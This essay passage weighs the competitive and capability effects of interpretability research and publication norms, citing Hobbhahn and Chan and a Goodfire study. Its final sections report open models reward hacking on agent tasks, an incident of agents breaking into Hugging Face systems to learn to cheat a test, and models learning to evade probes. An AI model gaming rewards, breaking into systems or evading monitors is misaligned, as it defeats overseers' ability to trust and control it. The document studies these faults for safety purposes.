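If the cautious developer gains 20% and its rival copies the method after six months, the cautious developer ends the year about a week behind, having recovered most of the time it lost to caution. A 50% gain would put it ahead if it could keep the method to itself for about four months.

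A gain that comes late helps much less. If the 50% gain came only after nine months, the cautious developer would be less than a week ahead at the end of the year, even if the rival never copied it.

The published evidence suggests that real gains are small and soon copied, which puts them in the upper left of the table. Gated attention, for example, helped roughly as much as 15–25% more training data would, but that isn't the same as 15–25% faster progress. A developer might get a new head start every year by finding new methods, but caution would also set it back every year. Secret gains could be larger, but nobody outside the laboratories can check.

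Interpretability can also help by reducing the effort that safety takes. If better tools halved that effort to 5% of the developer's total, a 20% gain that rivals copied after six months would leave the developer half a month ahead instead of a week behind. This saving doesn't depend on secrecy in the same way, because a rival that had no safety checks before gets no faster by copying an efficient one. Anthropic made a saving of this kind when it replaced a small classifier with a probe, so the competitive argument looks better for monitoring than for training or model design.

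### Faster progress for everyone

The table leaves out how far both developers get. If the careless developer copies a 20% gain after three months, it ends the year with 13.8 months of progress instead of 12. The cautious developer is less far behind than it would have been without interpretability, but that could be a bad trade for someone who mainly fears what careless developers will build.

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan took up this worry in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023). They described three ways the research could make AI more capable. It could produce an improvement directly, give other researchers an idea for one, or let them test their ideas faster. They thought it had done little of this so far, but didn't find that very reassuring, because they thought tools that are better for alignment would probably also be better for capability. The effect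 on capability may be small only because the tools are still poor.

One contributor to the discussion, named only as Lucius, expected that successful alignment would require enough understanding to write a model as good as GPT-2 by hand. Lucius thought this knowledge would probably also bring massive gains in capability.

*Interpretability externalities case study* presents the H3 architecture as an example of the problem. Anthropic's published work on induction heads inspired both H3 and Hyena, a later architecture that builds on H3. Lengthening a text from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens multiplies the computation for attention by 100, but for H3 only by about 13. A commenter replied that no such advance had lasted in the largest models. That reply is less convincing now, because hybrids like H3's are common, though H3 itself is not.

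Another commenter argued that any insight useful for both capability and alignment will mostly serve capability, because more people work on it and progress there is easier. But one more way to make models more capable may add little if many already exist, while a single workable alignment method could matter a great deal because there are few. The same commenter recommended studying models' values, since those findings would be hard to use for much else. Research on persona vectors comes fairly close to this, although a company can also use them to make its chatbot more pleasant.

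### Whether to publish

Hobbhahn and Chan recommend deciding case by case how widely to share interpretability research. Researchers would first show a few trusted people any work that could greatly increase capability, and publish the rest widely. They consider probes and other detection methods less risky than basic insights into how networks learn, because those insights could change how everyone builds models.

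The researchers they consulted disagreed about how much secrecy is worth its cost:

- Nate Soares would ideally create a large community that shares its findings freely among its members, keeps them from everyone else, and promises not to use them to advance capabilities until people understand intelligence well enough to do so wisely.
- Neel Nanda opposed secrecy because the field was still bad at interpretability and needed many more people, including academics who are excited about capability. Nanda cared more about choosing the right research in the first place.
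- Stephen Casper thought it would be good to make risk-averse developers more competitive, but warned that others could copy or misuse the work. Casper wanted people with no stake in the profits to do any risky research, a condition that staff at AI companies would rarely meet.

Casper's condition exposes a weakness in the competitive argument. A developer that keeps a gain secret protects its lead and avoids helping careless rivals, but it might then use the lead to release stronger models sooner instead of spending more time on safety. Commenters on the post, guessing from outside the company, disagreed about Anthropic on this point. One thought its interpretability team was probably under substantial pressure to do work that would help make models more capable, while another expected the team to choose its research almost entirely for itself.

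In Goodfire's essay, McGrath answers a more specific fear, that interpretability will help AI systems improve themselves repeatedly until they far exceed human abilities. McGrath says the company isn't trying to do this and doesn't need to, because its goal is scientific discovery. That requires AI agents and tools they can use to understand specialised models such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Because others seem to be racing towards superintelligence anyway, McGrath wants to speed up the development of alignment methods that might still work on much stronger models.

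This answer fits Goodfire's biology projects better than its work on language models. Intentional design is also meant for general-purpose models, and having a language model choose what they learn would automate part of AI development. Goodfire's customers don't have to share its intentions, and McGrath expects the company to release a substantial amount of its interpretability work. The case for going ahead therefore depends on the methods helping alignment more than they help capability, and nobody has measured whether they do.

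### Making careless developers safer

Being easy to copy is an advantage for a safety tool. A developer that would never pay for a second model to check every answer might still accept a probe. In the comments on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, one reader quotes the writer 1a3orn, who thinks interpretability tools will improve through wide use, as cars and software libraries did. 1a3orn would accept AI capabilities arriving six months sooner if, five years later, everyone could look inside their models fairly easily and did so.

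In Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), researchers tested three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three sets of tasks for AI agents and found that the models cheated to earn a reward in 50–96% of attempts. (They counted some fairly mild behaviour, such as reciting a solution from memory after being told to work it out.) They compared average activations on simple, invented code examples to find a direction for cheating. Probes built to detect it caught cheating that language models missed when reading the written reasoning, and worked on data unlike their training examples.

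Goodfire published the work, so any developer with access to its own model's weights can try the method. Even a careless developer has commercial reasons to do so. A coding agent that games its tests is a bad product, and an alarm during training can point to a broken task that would otherwise waste computing power. Even developers unconcerned about distant risks would want to prevent incidents like the one in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how to get away with cheating on a test.

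Cheap tools help less with faults that don't harm the developer, such as a model that hides its intentions but does good work for customers. A careless developer could ignore a probe's warning or, worse, penalise whatever the probe flags during training, which can teach the model to evade the probe.
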